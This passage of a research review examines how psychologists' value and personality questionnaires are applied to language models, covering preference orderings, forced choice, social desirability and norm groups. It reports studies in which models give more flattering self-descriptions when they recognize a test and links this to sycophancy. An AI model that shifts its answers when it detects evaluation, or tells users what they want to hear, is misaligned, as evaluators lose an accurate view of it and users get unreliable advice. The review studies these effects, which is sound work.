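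Noise is one explanation for inconsistent choices. Another is that a model has several orderings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it answers from one of these three with equal probability:

- privacy, care, creativity
- care, creativity, privacy
- creativity, privacy, care

Suppose a model answers each question from a definite ordering of privacy, care and creativity, but the ordering varies between questions. It could choose privacy over care two thirds of the time, care over creativity two thirds of the time, and creativity over privacy two thirds of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit would then give all three values the same strength, as if the model had no priorities.

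Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, city populations and atomic half-lives. If a model has a single ordering with equally noisy options, and usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. In nearly all cases, the models violated this rule more than chance would explain.

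That result counts against Bradley-Terry and Elo scores, but less clearly against the utilities of Mazeika and colleagues, which allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model picks the first over the second with probability 0.92 but over the third with probability only 0.74, which breaks the rule even though the outcomes have a single ordering. But unequal noise can't produce a true cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found true cycles too. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

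They then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings. In most cases the mixture predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ordering. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when a single ordering accounts for all the answers.

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
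| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (fit did not converge well) | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the orderings on moral questions are distinct systems of value. But several models also needed more than one ordering for city populations, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Similar confusion could produce extra orderings on moral questions. The highest counts of orderings are also uncertain, because in simulated data the method reliably recovered up to four orderings but did worse with five.

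Whatever the orderings represent, their average may not describe any answer that users receive. Mixtures also make the missing level a bigger problem, because the scores in each ordering have their own arbitrary constant. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that identifying the parameters is subtler for mixtures than for a single ordering.

### What forced pairs can reveal

Despite these problems, pairwise choices show which value a respondent gives up when two conflict, which Rokeach saw as an advantage of ranking over rating. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright, yet its choices imply unequal exchange rates between them. Jee and Shaw note that training teaches models to hedge when a question invites a value judgment. An instruction to answer only "A" or "B" leaves no room for hedging.

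Pairs also suit models because, as Trhlik and colleagues explain, models struggle to use absolute scales consistently, whereas relative judgments don't require respondents to interpret a scale the same way. This is a good reason to use pairs to measure priorities, but not levels, which can't be compared without a shared scale. STONIC compares ratings, choices and free text to address the separate question of whether choices predict behavior better than ratings do.

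A forced choice can also produce a preference where no value is at stake. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues had five models choose between numbers, baby names and invented cities (*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, 2026). The models picked the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time. Four of the five chose names beginning with a vowel over other names about 75% of the time. Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence of a value unless researchers rule out such surface features. Averaging over both orders of presentation, as Mazeika and colleagues do, turns a habit of answering "A" into a tie, but it would not remove a preference for names beginning with a vowel.

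## Social desirability in people and in models

Respondents may also choose an answer because it sounds flattering. In 1953 the psychologist Allen Edwards reported that the more desirable judges rated a trait, the more likely people were to say they had it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes his later description of what psychologists call socially desirable responding, the tendency to say that desirable statements are true of oneself and to reject undesirable ones.

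Social desirability makes ratings ambiguous. Someone who agrees with "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" may be unusually honest or may want to look good. The sentence comes from the Marlowe-Crowne scale, a 1960 questionnaire of statements that most people would like to be true of them but few can honestly claim. Researchers use it to find respondents who may be giving answers that make them look better.

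Edwards's own remedy was forced choice. His Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, published in the 1950s, pairs statements about different motives, such as achievement and order, that judges had found about equally desirable. This technique is called desirability matching. If both options look equally good, respondents can't choose the one that makes them look better, so their actual preferences should decide. Brown writes that the main reason for using forced choice in personality tests has been the hope of reducing socially desirable responding.

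### Why matching can fail

Desirability depends on the role a person wants to fill. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, pair "Get chores done right away" with "Make friends easily" because both statements scored 8.07 on a nine-point scale of desirability. An applicant would probably choose the first for a cleaning job and the second for a sales job. This fits the finding by Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, that scores on forced-choice tests rose more for traits relevant to the job than for other traits.

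Pairing can also change how people read the statements. Judges who rate statements one at a time have no reason to ask whether tidiness is more admirable than friendliness. Respondents who must choose between the two do, and a difference too small to show up on a rating scale can then decide their answer. Average ratings also hide disagreement. A statement that half the judges admire and half find boastful may have the same average as one that everybody mildly likes, but few respondents will find the two equally attractive.

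Statements about values are hard to match for social desirability because most people approve of helping others more than of having power over them. To match them, a designer has to make the power statement more attractive or the helping statement less so. "Leading a team well" is about as flattering as "helping a friend", but it may no longer measure the wish for power.

### How much people fake

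Researchers measure faking by comparing people's scores when asked to answer honestly with their scores when asked to make the best possible impression, or by comparing job applicants with people who have nothing to gain. They express the rise in scores in standard deviations. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) pooled studies of instructed faking, nearly all of which used ratings, and Nguyen and McDaniel (2001) did the same for forced choice. Christiansen and colleagues (2005) and Bowen and colleagues (2002) each compared the two formats in a single study.

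| Comparison | Rise with ratings | Rise with forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies, different people under each instruction | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pooled studies, same people under both instructions | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Christiansen and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Bowen and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Forced choice does better in every row, but the margins vary widely, and Heggestad and colleagues (2006) found about the same amount of faking in both formats.

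Cao and Drasgow report the most favorable estimate. They compared forced-choice scores from low-stakes and high-stakes settings and found that scores were only 0.06 higher overall when the stakes were high. Tests whose statements were balanced in desirability consistently resisted faking better than others.

The 0.06 may understate how much people fake, for two reasons. First, on a fully ipsative test, the points gained on some scales always equal the points lost on others, so the average change is zero however much people fake. Including such tests pulls the overall figure toward zero. Second, one study supplied more than 120,000 of the respondents. Trent and colleagues (2020) pointed out that its supposedly honest group took the test alongside real selection measures, and that nobody told them it was only for research. Both groups may therefore have been trying to look good.

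Results for separate traits are more informative. In six samples, a total of 366 people took fully ipsative tests under both instructions. Their conscientiousness scores rose by 1.08 standard deviations and their extraversion scores by 0.87, while their agreeableness scores fell by 0.49. People seem to have given their limited points to the traits they thought an employer would want. On partially ipsative tests, conscientiousness rose by only 0.41. Among real applicants, conscientiousness was about 0.35 higher than in the honest comparison groups, and the other four traits barely differed.

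If faking raises every applicant's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the employer hires the same people. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023) therefore looked at more than average scores in their meta-analysis, *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*. They also examined how much faking lowers a test's ability to predict behavior, as Stehlík (2024) explains in *Fighting with faking in personality assessments*. The meta-analysis is part of the evidence that forced choice reduces faking in people, though the size of the benefit depends heavily on how the test is built and scored.

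### Substance or style

It isn't obvious that a values questionnaire should remove the effect of desirability, since a person who holds a value will find statements about it desirable.

Schwartz, Verkasalo, Antonovsky and Sagiv addressed this problem in *Value Priorities and Social Desirability* (1997) and summarized their answer in the subtitle, "Much Substance, Some Style". Someone who cares a lot about conformity might also score high on the Marlowe-Crowne scale. On the "style" view, this person adjusts answers to make a good impression, so researchers should correct the value scores. On the "substance" view, the person really does try to meet other people's expectations, in daily life as well as on questionnaires. The high Marlowe-Crowne score is then a result of valuing conformity, and correcting for it would remove part of what the inventory is supposed to measure.

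Researchers can check people's questionnaire answers by asking their friends and colleagues, or by comparing anonymous answers with answers that an employer will see. Both checks assume that the person had priorities before the test began.

### Models that recognize a questionnaire

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. They varied how many questions each model saw at once and started a new session for each batch. GPT-4 described itself very differently when it saw 20 questions instead of one.

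| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction that people approve of. The other models' scores did too, to differing degrees. Between one question and ten, the shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 but only 0.18 for Llama 2. Newer and larger models generally shifted more.

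Salecha and colleagues think the models infer that someone is evaluating them. When shown five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality test with over 90% accuracy. Showing GPT-4 a single question and telling it that it was taking such a test had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once, so the length of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. A habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation either, because it would push scores the other way on reverse-worded questions. When every question was reversed, the shift toward desirable answers shrank by roughly half but did not disappear.

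It is less clear which set of answers is distorted. GPT-4's scores for single questions lie close to 3, the middle of the scale, so they may be noncommittal rather than candid. The problem is more obvious in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026), in which four models answered health questionnaires as "a random member of the public", seeing the questions either one at a time or all together. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when the questions came together. GPT-4o mini's depression score dropped from 17.5 to 5.6 on a 27-point scale, although its reported drinking went up.

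The general population averages about 3 on that depression scale. All four models had scored above 13 when they saw the questions separately, so the more desirable answers were also the more realistic ones. O'Malley warns against reading much into comparisons with human averages, since nobody knows what sort of person the models' answers represented. Still, a shift toward the desirable end doesn't by itself prove that a model's answers got worse. The longer prompt might also have led the model to adopt a more clinical style or move toward the middle of the scale. O'Malley suggests padding the single questions with neutral ones, so that the prompts are equally long and differ only in whether the model can recognize the test.

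Value profiles seem at least as exposed to this effect. Rozen's team put all 57 portraits of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) into one prompt, which makes the questionnaire easy to recognize, and the PVQ has no reverse-worded portraits that might reduce the shift. Hadar-Shoval's team asked each model to answer according to the personality its creators wanted it to have, which comes close to asking for the approved answer. The models rated universalism high and power low, as one would expect from such a request, though the result may also have other causes.

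### Nine models told to look good

Okada and colleagues tested Edwards's remedy on language models, using personality statements rather than values. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate 100 statements about the Big Five 30 times, scoring how desirable each statement was "for an adult person" on a nine-point scale. They then dropped two statements about voting and used an optimization program to choose 30 pairs from the rest. The two statements in each pair described different traits and differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points.

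The researchers also wrote 50 personas with known levels of each trait, described by adjectives with qualifiers such as "extremely" or "a bit". Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played every persona. In each role, the model rated the 60 statements one by one from 1 to 7 and answered the 30 pairs on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". It did both twice, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give "a really good impression".

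The researchers scored both formats with item response models, using a version of Thurstonian IRT for the pairs. For every model and trait, they divided the average change in score between the two instructions by the standard deviation of that change across the personas. A positive result means a shift toward the desirable end.

| | Ratings of 60 statements | 30 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significant shifts, out of 45 | 45 | 4 |
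| Match with the personas' intended traits | Usually higher | Somewhat lower, mostly 0.50 or above |

Every model could make its persona look better on all five traits when it answered with ratings. With matched pairs, most shifts were small, though some models still had noticeable ones. Okada and colleagues suggest ratings when the aim is to recover a persona under honest conditions, and matched pairs when the model has a reason to present itself well.

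The difference between 45 and 4 exaggerates the contrast a little. With 50 personas and a correction for the number of tests, a shift had to reach about 0.5 to count as significant, so some shifts were left out even though the researchers treat only those below 0.2 as negligible. The pairs also produced half as many answers as the ratings, which probably explains some of their poorer match with the personas.

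The models' desirability ratings of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, which reduces the worry about using models as judges. But the study validated them on single words, not whole statements, and the two judges were also among the nine models that took the test. It is also unclear how far the results apply to models not told to fake, because the instruction shows how much a format lets a model improve its image, not how much models do so on their own.

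### What matched pairs leave out

Part of the improvement may come from something the pairs can't detect. Neuroticism is the only one of the five traits whose high end is undesirable, and among the 30 pairs, every one that combines a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one involves neuroticism. If neuroticism is scored as its opposite, emotional stability, every pair compares either two good qualities or two faults. Matching statements for desirability makes this nearly inevitable, as it does in tests for people.

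An instruction to look good tends to raise all the good qualities together. For example, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both received the top desirability rating of 9. If a persona presents itself as more respectful and calmer by equal amounts, the difference between the two traits stays the same, and so does the expected answer. The model may be faking as much as before, but the score doesn't change. Some of the rise would affect the score only if the statements differed in how strongly they reflect their traits.

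Okada and colleagues foresaw a related objection, that a format could seem resistant to faking just because it measures nothing. The match with the personas answers that objection, but it doesn't show that the pairs measure absolute levels. In the distribution from which the researchers drew the personas, the good ends of the five traits correlate at about 0.31 on average. Clemans's formula then implies that purely relative scores could still correlate at about 0.74 with the intended traits. A test that recovers priorities and little else might therefore produce a match somewhat above 0.50.

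Centering the ratings would also cancel a uniform rise. If centered ratings shifted as little as the paired scores did, the gain would come mostly from discarding the overall level rather than from matching. The existing data would be enough to check this.

The same limitation is part of the tradeoff Chawota's team found in tests for people, between resisting faking and measuring trait levels. It matters less for learning a model's priorities than for learning whether the model is agreeable at all.

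### Matched statements without personas

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, asked six models about their own "nature as an AI" instead of giving them characters to play. The models rated 120 Big Five statements and ranked them in blocks of three. The statements in a block could differ in desirability by up to two points on a ten-point scale, a much looser match than in the later study.

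The ratings and rankings gave broadly similar profiles, with high conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were almost tied in the ratings, but conscientiousness was clearly higher in the rankings for most models. Extraversion was low to moderate in the ratings and much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rankings describe the models more accurately, since a language model doesn't need parties or friendships.

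Another explanation is that the statements were matched for the wrong role. People may admire cheerfulness and carefulness equally in each other, but a company that sells an AI assistant wants it to be careful more than cheerful. A model that tries to look like a good assistant would then rank conscientiousness high and extraversion low, which is the pattern in the rankings. Ordinary ratings provide some evidence for this explanation. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored well above the human average on conscientiousness (4.69 against 3.55) but slightly below it on extraversion (3.10 against 3.18), so it didn't raise every trait that people admire in each other.

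Li and colleagues also report that forced choice was more consistent than ratings for five of the six models. For GPT-4o, the consistency index was 0.92 with rankings and 0.73 with ratings. But the two figures measure different things. For rankings, the index is the share of comparisons that came out the same way when the statements appeared in a different order. For ratings, it reflects how well the positively and negatively worded statements about a trait agree. Answering at random would give about 0.66 on the first index and close to 1 on the second. The claim that rankings depend less on temperature also lacks a valid comparison, because the researchers varied the temperature only for the rankings.

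The low rating scores do reveal a real problem. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.33, which means its average answers to opposite statements about a trait were far from consistent, as if it had agreed with both or rejected both. Forced choice prevents this because, as Brown explains, it removes any habit that affects all answers equally.

Refusals are a bigger problem for forced-choice questionnaires than for rating scales. A model can give a statement such as "insult people" a low rating, but its safety training may lead it to refuse to rank a block of three that contains the statement. Li and colleagues repeated the question until they got a valid ranking, which they admit may have made the answers less authentic.

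### A bias or the disposition itself

All these remedies are based on an idea about job applicants. An applicant has some real level of conscientiousness, formed over many years, and a temporary reason to exaggerate it. Removing that reason should reveal the real level.

A chatbot, by contrast, is trained on human judgments of which responses are better, and people tend to prefer polite, careful and kind ones. Salecha's team thinks this training probably caused the shift they saw, according to *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, a news summary of the 2024 study. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models and compared some of them before and after such training, which suggested that training moved the scores toward desirable traits. Four of the five traits also became almost impossible to tell apart, with correlations of at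 least 0.92, as if most of the questions measured a single tendency to give approved answers.

Is that tendency a bias that hides the model's disposition, or is it the disposition?

The best argument for calling the shift toward desirable answers a bias is that it depends on the number of questions in the prompt. That number shouldn't matter if GPT-4 really were 1.42 standard deviations more conscientious than its answers to single questions suggest. Someone who uses the score to predict how a model will treat its users needs the answers it would give when nothing looks like a test. The comparison with a human faker also works quite well when a model plays a persona, because the persona has an intended level of each trait and a model that plays a rude character as polite has got the character wrong.

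However, a model without a persona may have no earlier, truer character hidden behind its approved answers. Before the training, it only continued text, and it could write as a good character or a bad one. If the training made it both describe itself as considerate and act considerately, its high score is correct. Correcting that score for social desirability would be like correcting a nurse's benevolence score because nursing school rewards kindness. The argument is stronger for values than for personality because developers deliberately train models to hold values that people approve of.

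A scale might also measure a real and lasting disposition of the model other than the one it names. Okada and colleagues compare socially desirable responding to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. A model that seeks approval will claim to be benevolent because people approve of benevolence. Its score is signal, because it reflects how the model behaves, but a researcher who labels it "benevolence" has misread it.

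All of these possibilities predict a high score, so the questionnaire can't separate them, but ordinary tasks could. Suppose a user shows a model a plan to put all their savings into a failing business. In one version the user asks what could go wrong, and in the other they obviously hope for praise. Neither version contains any sign of a test.

| What explains the high benevolence score | Warns a user who asks for problems | Warns a user who hopes for praise |
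|---|---|---|
| The model adjusts its answers when it recognizes a test | No | No |
| The model seeks approval | Yes | No |
| The model cares about the user's welfare | Yes | Yes |

Real models would fall between these rows, and one task would not be enough to place them, since a model may fail to warn a user because it misses the danger or follows a rule about financial advice. With many tasks and many models, researchers could check whether models with higher scores warn more users of the second kind. They could also compare a model before and after training. A rise in its benevolence score is signal if the model also gives more warnings, including unwelcome ones, and bias if only the score rises.

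The answer would also affect the choice of format. If a developer successfully trained a model to care more about all three of users' welfare, honesty and fairness, an inventory that pairs these values with each other and matches them for desirability could show no change.

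## Norms and the missing comparison group

A benevolence score of 5.2 on a six-point scale is slightly below average if the average person scores 5.4. Psychologists interpret a score by comparing it with the scores of a norm group, a sample of people who took the same test under the same conditions. They may convert the score to a percentile, the share of the group that scored lower, or to a scale on which the group's average is 50 and its standard deviation is 10. The result depends on who is in the group. Researchers who test language models have mostly used human norm groups or none at all.

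### Student norms for the *Study of Values*

Choosing a norm group was difficult even when all the respondents were people. Sidanius (1974) reviewed four decades of research with the *Study of Values*, and much of it compares American college students with other American college students. In 1934 Harris tested 338 students at Lehigh University, whose averages were close to the published figures for male students except for a lower score on the religious scale. Students at Reed College scored above the published figures on the theoretical and aesthetic scales, and seniors scored higher than sophomores on both. The psychologist Elizabeth Duffy thought college itself had changed the students' values. If so, a student could move from average to above average on the aesthetic scale by staying in college, because the norms stay the same.

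Men and women also scored differently, so the test's publishers reported separate figures for each sex. The same aesthetic score can therefore be high for one sex and ordinary for the other. Sidanius criticizes a 1970 factor analysis for pooling 102 men and 48 women, because the six scales relate to each other differently in the two sexes.

The norm tables also became outdated. Allport and his colleagues revised the test in 1951 and 1960, and Sidanius still recommended the 1960 edition in 1974, partly for its well-established norms. He was advising a project on young people in Örebro, Sweden, most of them born in 1955, who had little in common with American students of the 1950s.

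Some researchers recruited their own comparison groups instead. In 1971 Blois gave the test to 196 hippie parents and 147 other parents on the American west coast. The hippies scored higher on the aesthetic and social scales and lower on the theoretical and economic ones. A table of student scores from 1960 could not have shown whether hippie parents differed from other parents of their time and region.

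### Standardizing scores that have a fixed total

Norms for the *Study of Values* are also limited because its scores are ipsative. A percentile on the aesthetic scale shows at most whether beauty ranks unusually high among a person's own six values.

Clemans uses the same ten invented graduate students to show what happens when researchers standardize such scores. He first makes their scores ipsative, then rescales each attribute to a group average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

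| | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 2, original standard scores | 58 | 67 | 63 | 50 |
| Person 2, standardized ipsative scores | 46 | 71 | 63 | 37 |
| Person 10, original standard scores | 50 | 39 | 44 | 50 |
| Person 10, standardized ipsative scores | 62 | 31 | 43 | 56 |

Person 10 was exactly average on attributes I and IV, but now scores 62 and 56. Person 2 was well above average on attribute I and now appears below average.

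Two separate steps cause this. Making the scores ipsative gave person 10 the same score, 29.2, on both attributes, which is above the group average of 25.0 because person 10 did poorly on the other two. Standardizing then divided this lead of 4.2 points by the spread of each attribute's ipsative scores. The spread was 3.65 for attribute I and 7.29 for attribute IV:

Attribute I: 50 + 10 × 4.2/3.65 ≈ 62

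Attribute IV: 50 + 10 × 4.2/7.29 ≈ 56

Standardizing therefore distorts comparisons between a person's own scales, so Clemans advises against dividing by the spread.

Dropping a scale from a test can also change standardized scores. Person 8 scored 50 on attribute II and 43 on attribute III when the test had four attributes. When Clemans repeated the calculation without attribute IV, this person scored 58 on both.

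Norms for ipsative scores can still be useful. At Lehigh, students of medicine, chemical engineering and teaching had the highest theoretical scores, while students of law and business were among the highest on the political scale. These differences make sense as differences in priorities. The dispute is mostly about reading them as differences in the strength of each value, which the word "high" on a score report encourages.

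### Four chatbots and 49 cultural groups

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues tested Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the PVQ-RR in August 2023, at their default settings. They compared the results with data from the same 49 cultural groups that Rozen's team used. Researchers around the world had collected these samples for their own projects between 2017 and 2020 and shared the data with Schwartz. The samples ranged from 129 to 6,867 people.

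The team compared each model's average centered score on each of the 19 values with the median of the 49 groups.

| Value | Models compared with the human median |
|---|---|
| Universalism | All four higher |
| Self-direction | Higher, except GPT-3.5 |
| Achievement, power and face (protecting one's public image) | All four lower |
| Security | Lower, except GPT-3.5 on the security of society |
| Benevolence and conformity | No agreement between models |

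In some of these comparisons, the result for one of the four models fell just short of statistical significance. A further analysis could distinguish the four models by their profiles.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire can measure "value-like" structures in language models, but they warn against treating these as human values. They describe the profiles as liberal and typical of modern Western cultures, and worry about models counseling patients from more conservative backgrounds. For example, a model that ranks self-direction far above tradition might stress a patient's independence and neglect the family.

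The human median describes groups, and group averages usually vary much less than individual scores, so a score that would be extreme for a country can be unremarkable for a person. Suppose individual scores on universalism have a standard deviation of 0.8 and group averages have one of 0.2. A model that scores 0.4 above the median would then be higher than about 98% of the groups but only about 69% of individuals.

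The instructions also differed, since the models were asked to describe the personality their creators wanted. Some of the gap on power may therefore reflect the difference between what people admit about themselves and what a company would want from its product.

The study's chart of differences has the same problem as Clemans's standardized scores. It shows t values, which divide a difference by its uncertainty:

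t = (model's average − human median) / (spread of the model's answers / √number of runs)

Suppose a model scores 0.5 above the median on one value, with a standard deviation of 0.5 over ten runs, and 0.2 above it on another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The t values are 3.2 and 6.3, so the smaller difference gets the deeper color on the chart. Running the questionnaire 1,000 times instead of ten would multiply every t value by about ten without changing the model.

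The team also gave the models two mental health dilemmas, ten times each, one between universalism and power and the other between self-direction and tradition. All 80 answers favored universalism or self-direction, which the researchers took as evidence that the profiles predict choices. But GPT-3.5 chose self-direction every time, even though its self-direction score was no higher than the human median. A choice between two values depends on which is stronger in that model, and researchers can find that out without a norm group.

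### Profiles without a human norm

Pellert and colleagues studied six older English-language models related to BERT, a Google model from 2018. These models were not chatbots. The researchers scored the probability of each answer instead of written replies, so they didn't need repeated runs.

On the PVQ-RR, most of the models scored low on most of the ten values. DistilRoBERTa was relatively low on everything except hedonism, stimulation and, to some extent, benevolence. DeBERTa scored high on achievement, and higher with the male wording of the portraits than with the female wording. Pellert and colleagues did not compare these profiles with a human sample, so "low" means close to the "not like me at all" end of the answer scale. The scores can be used to compare values within each model, but not to tell whether a person with the same scores would be unusual.

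The same team did compare the models' moral beliefs with those of people, in this case politically moderate Americans, and found that the models put more weight on authority, group loyalty and purity. Conservatives usually stress these concerns, so the models might have looked ordinary next to conservative Americans.

Pellert's models thus leaned conservative, while Hadar-Shoval's leaned liberal. The two studies used different models, questionnaires and comparison groups, so this contrast can't show that the values of language models shifted between them.

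### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the four chatbots from 2023. In *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025) used the PVQ-RR on newer models, including some from the ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini families. The models generally stressed universalism and other values that benefit people at large, so the emphasis on universalism that Hadar-Shoval's team found in the earlier chatbots seems to have persisted. The newer models differed notably on self-direction, and also on benevolence and adherence to rules, as the earlier chatbots did.

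In 2026 *The Economist* scored 25 models on the World Values Survey, a long-running poll of people in many countries. Tunguz (2026), an investor who discusses the results on his blog, points out that a model's maker did not predict its scores well. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 scored almost identically, although rival companies in different countries made them. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored far apart, so a profile of one DeepSeek model is weak evidence about its successor.

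### What counts as one respondent

A human norm group contains many people, most of whom take the test once. Hadar-Shoval's data contain four models that took it ten times each, and the team treated the 40 runs as 40 respondents when calculating reliability and correlations between values. Reliability ranged from 0.74 for tradition to 0.97 for stimulation, far above the 0.37 that Schwartz found for tradition among Israeli students. Part of the difference probably comes from pooling. If Claude 2 rates all the stimulation portraits low in every run and Bard rates them all high, the items will correlate across the 40 runs, even though those runs came from only four models.

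Running a language model repeatedly is more like retesting one person who has forgotten the previous test than testing a group of people. When researchers retested people on the *Study of Values* after a month, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.89 on average, and at 0.77 for the social scale. Correlations like these measure how stable a score is, but not how much people differ from each other, which a psychologist needs to know before calling anyone's score unusual.

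The spread of repeated answers also depends on what the researcher varies. The spread comes mainly from the temperature when the prompt is fixed, but it also includes the effect of the prompt when each run uses a different one. Suppose a model's security score is 0.3 above the human median. Its answers have a spread of 0.1 when the prompt stays the same, and changing the prompt adds a spread of 0.4.

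| Ten runs with | Spread | t value |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| Ten different prompts | 0.41 | 2.3 |

Hadar-Shoval's team required a t value of at least 2.53, so the difference between the model and people would be significant in the top row but not in the bottom one. In the team's own study, a second prompt with slightly different wording gave very similar results. But both prompts asked about the personality the model's creators wanted, and the team acknowledges that it did not test how much a prompt could change the scores.

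Hadar-Shoval and colleagues defend treating a model as a single respondent. They argue that people can guess how someone from another culture would fill in a questionnaire, and nobody concludes from this that the people guessing have no values of their own. Likewise, a model's ability to play many characters doesn't prove that it lacks a stable profile.

This is a fair reply to the claim that role-play rules out stable values, but it doesn't show that the answers to one prompt are the stable profile. A person who stops imagining someone else goes back to answering as themselves, whereas a model always answers from some prompt, and a company that builds a product on it usually adds its own instructions.

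Like Rozen's team, other researchers have compared a model with a whole population. Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a map of 107 countries and territories, reproduced in EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map*. Each model and each country is a single point. A country's point averages the answers of people who disagree with each other and would still disagree if surveyed again, whereas a model's point averages its answers across whatever the researchers varied.

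Evidence from real use suggests that a model's values partly depend on the situation. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, identified 3,307 values in hundreds of thousands of conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Some, such as transparency, appeared across many contexts, while others varied with the context. A profile could weight each situation by how often it occurs in real use, but outside researchers seldom have the data to do this.

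For most practical purposes, the best unit is probably a particular version of a model with its instructions and settings, because that is what a hospital or a ministry chooses. Researchers could test it with a range of prompts drawn from its intended work, and report how much its answers vary across prompts separately from how much they vary across repeated runs. Each system would count as one respondent, however many answers it gave.

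### Norms from people or norms from models

The main argument for human norms is that the public knows what people are like. A patient learns something from hearing that a chatbot puts less weight on tradition than people in the patient's own community do, but hearing that it scores at the 40th percentile of language models would mean little to most patients. Loewen-Colón explains the appeal of human questionnaires in the Smith School of Business interview *The culture clash with AI bots*. He argues that asking models about their values seems to be the only tool outsiders have until companies release their guardrails, training data and model weights.

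Human norms can also reveal a bias that all models share. All four models in Hadar-Shoval's study scored below the human median on power. If they had been compared only with each other, at least one would have had an average or high power score, and the shared tendency would not have been visible.

However, models need not match the human average. Few people would want a chatbot to care about status and control as much as the typical person does. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues show that models differ from people and rather quickly treat the difference as a problem, but whether it is one depends on the model's job. For a model that counsels patients, a sample of therapists would be a more useful comparison than the general public, just as earlier researchers used the *Study of Values* to compare occupations.

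With norms built from many models, a buyer could see whether a system is unusual among those on offer. Researchers have been comparing models with each other for some time. The Decoder's *ChatGPT, Claude & Co share moral values* describes an early study by FAR AI and Columbia University, which put about 1,360 moral scenarios to 28 models. The 106 models in *Do LLMs Have Values?* would be enough to calculate rough percentiles, and Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models on personality. These comparisons are not norms in the full sense, which would require a defined population of models, a fixed procedure and a rule for updating the figures.

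Related models make that population hard to define. Suppose a model scores higher on security than 14 of 20 other models, which puts it at the 70th percentile. If one developer then releases 20 variants of a lower-scoring model, the first model scores higher than 34 of 40 and rises to the 85th percentile without changing. Counting one model per company wouldn't solve this, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had nearly identical results, while two DeepSeek models differed more. Researchers would have to group models by how similarly they answer or by what is known about their training.

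Shared training data also makes the group's average less certain than the number of models suggests. If n models have scores that correlate at r because of what they share, their average is only as precise as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent models. With 100 models and a correlation of 0.3, this is about three. The problem matters if researchers want to generalize to models that nobody has tested or built yet. It doesn't matter if the norm group includes every model on the market, since a percentile then simply describes that market on a given date.

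Pellert and colleagues found that their six English-language models had surprisingly similar personality profiles. Standardizing scores within such a group would make a trivial gap look large, because it divides by a small spread, as in Clemans's example. A report should therefore give the difference in points on the answer scale beside any percentile.

A market norm also goes out of date within months. If developers train their next models to put more weight on security, an older model's percentile for security will fall even if its answers stay the same. Researchers could avoid this by keeping a fixed set of reference models whose weights anyone can download and run. Pellert and colleagues call for "frozen" versions because companies can change a model behind a web interface without telling anyone. Researchers can also give a frozen set new questionnaires years later, which they could not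 do with the students whose answers produced the 1960 norms. The set would gradually stop resembling the models people use, so researchers would still need current figures to say what is typical.

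## Cultural and language bias

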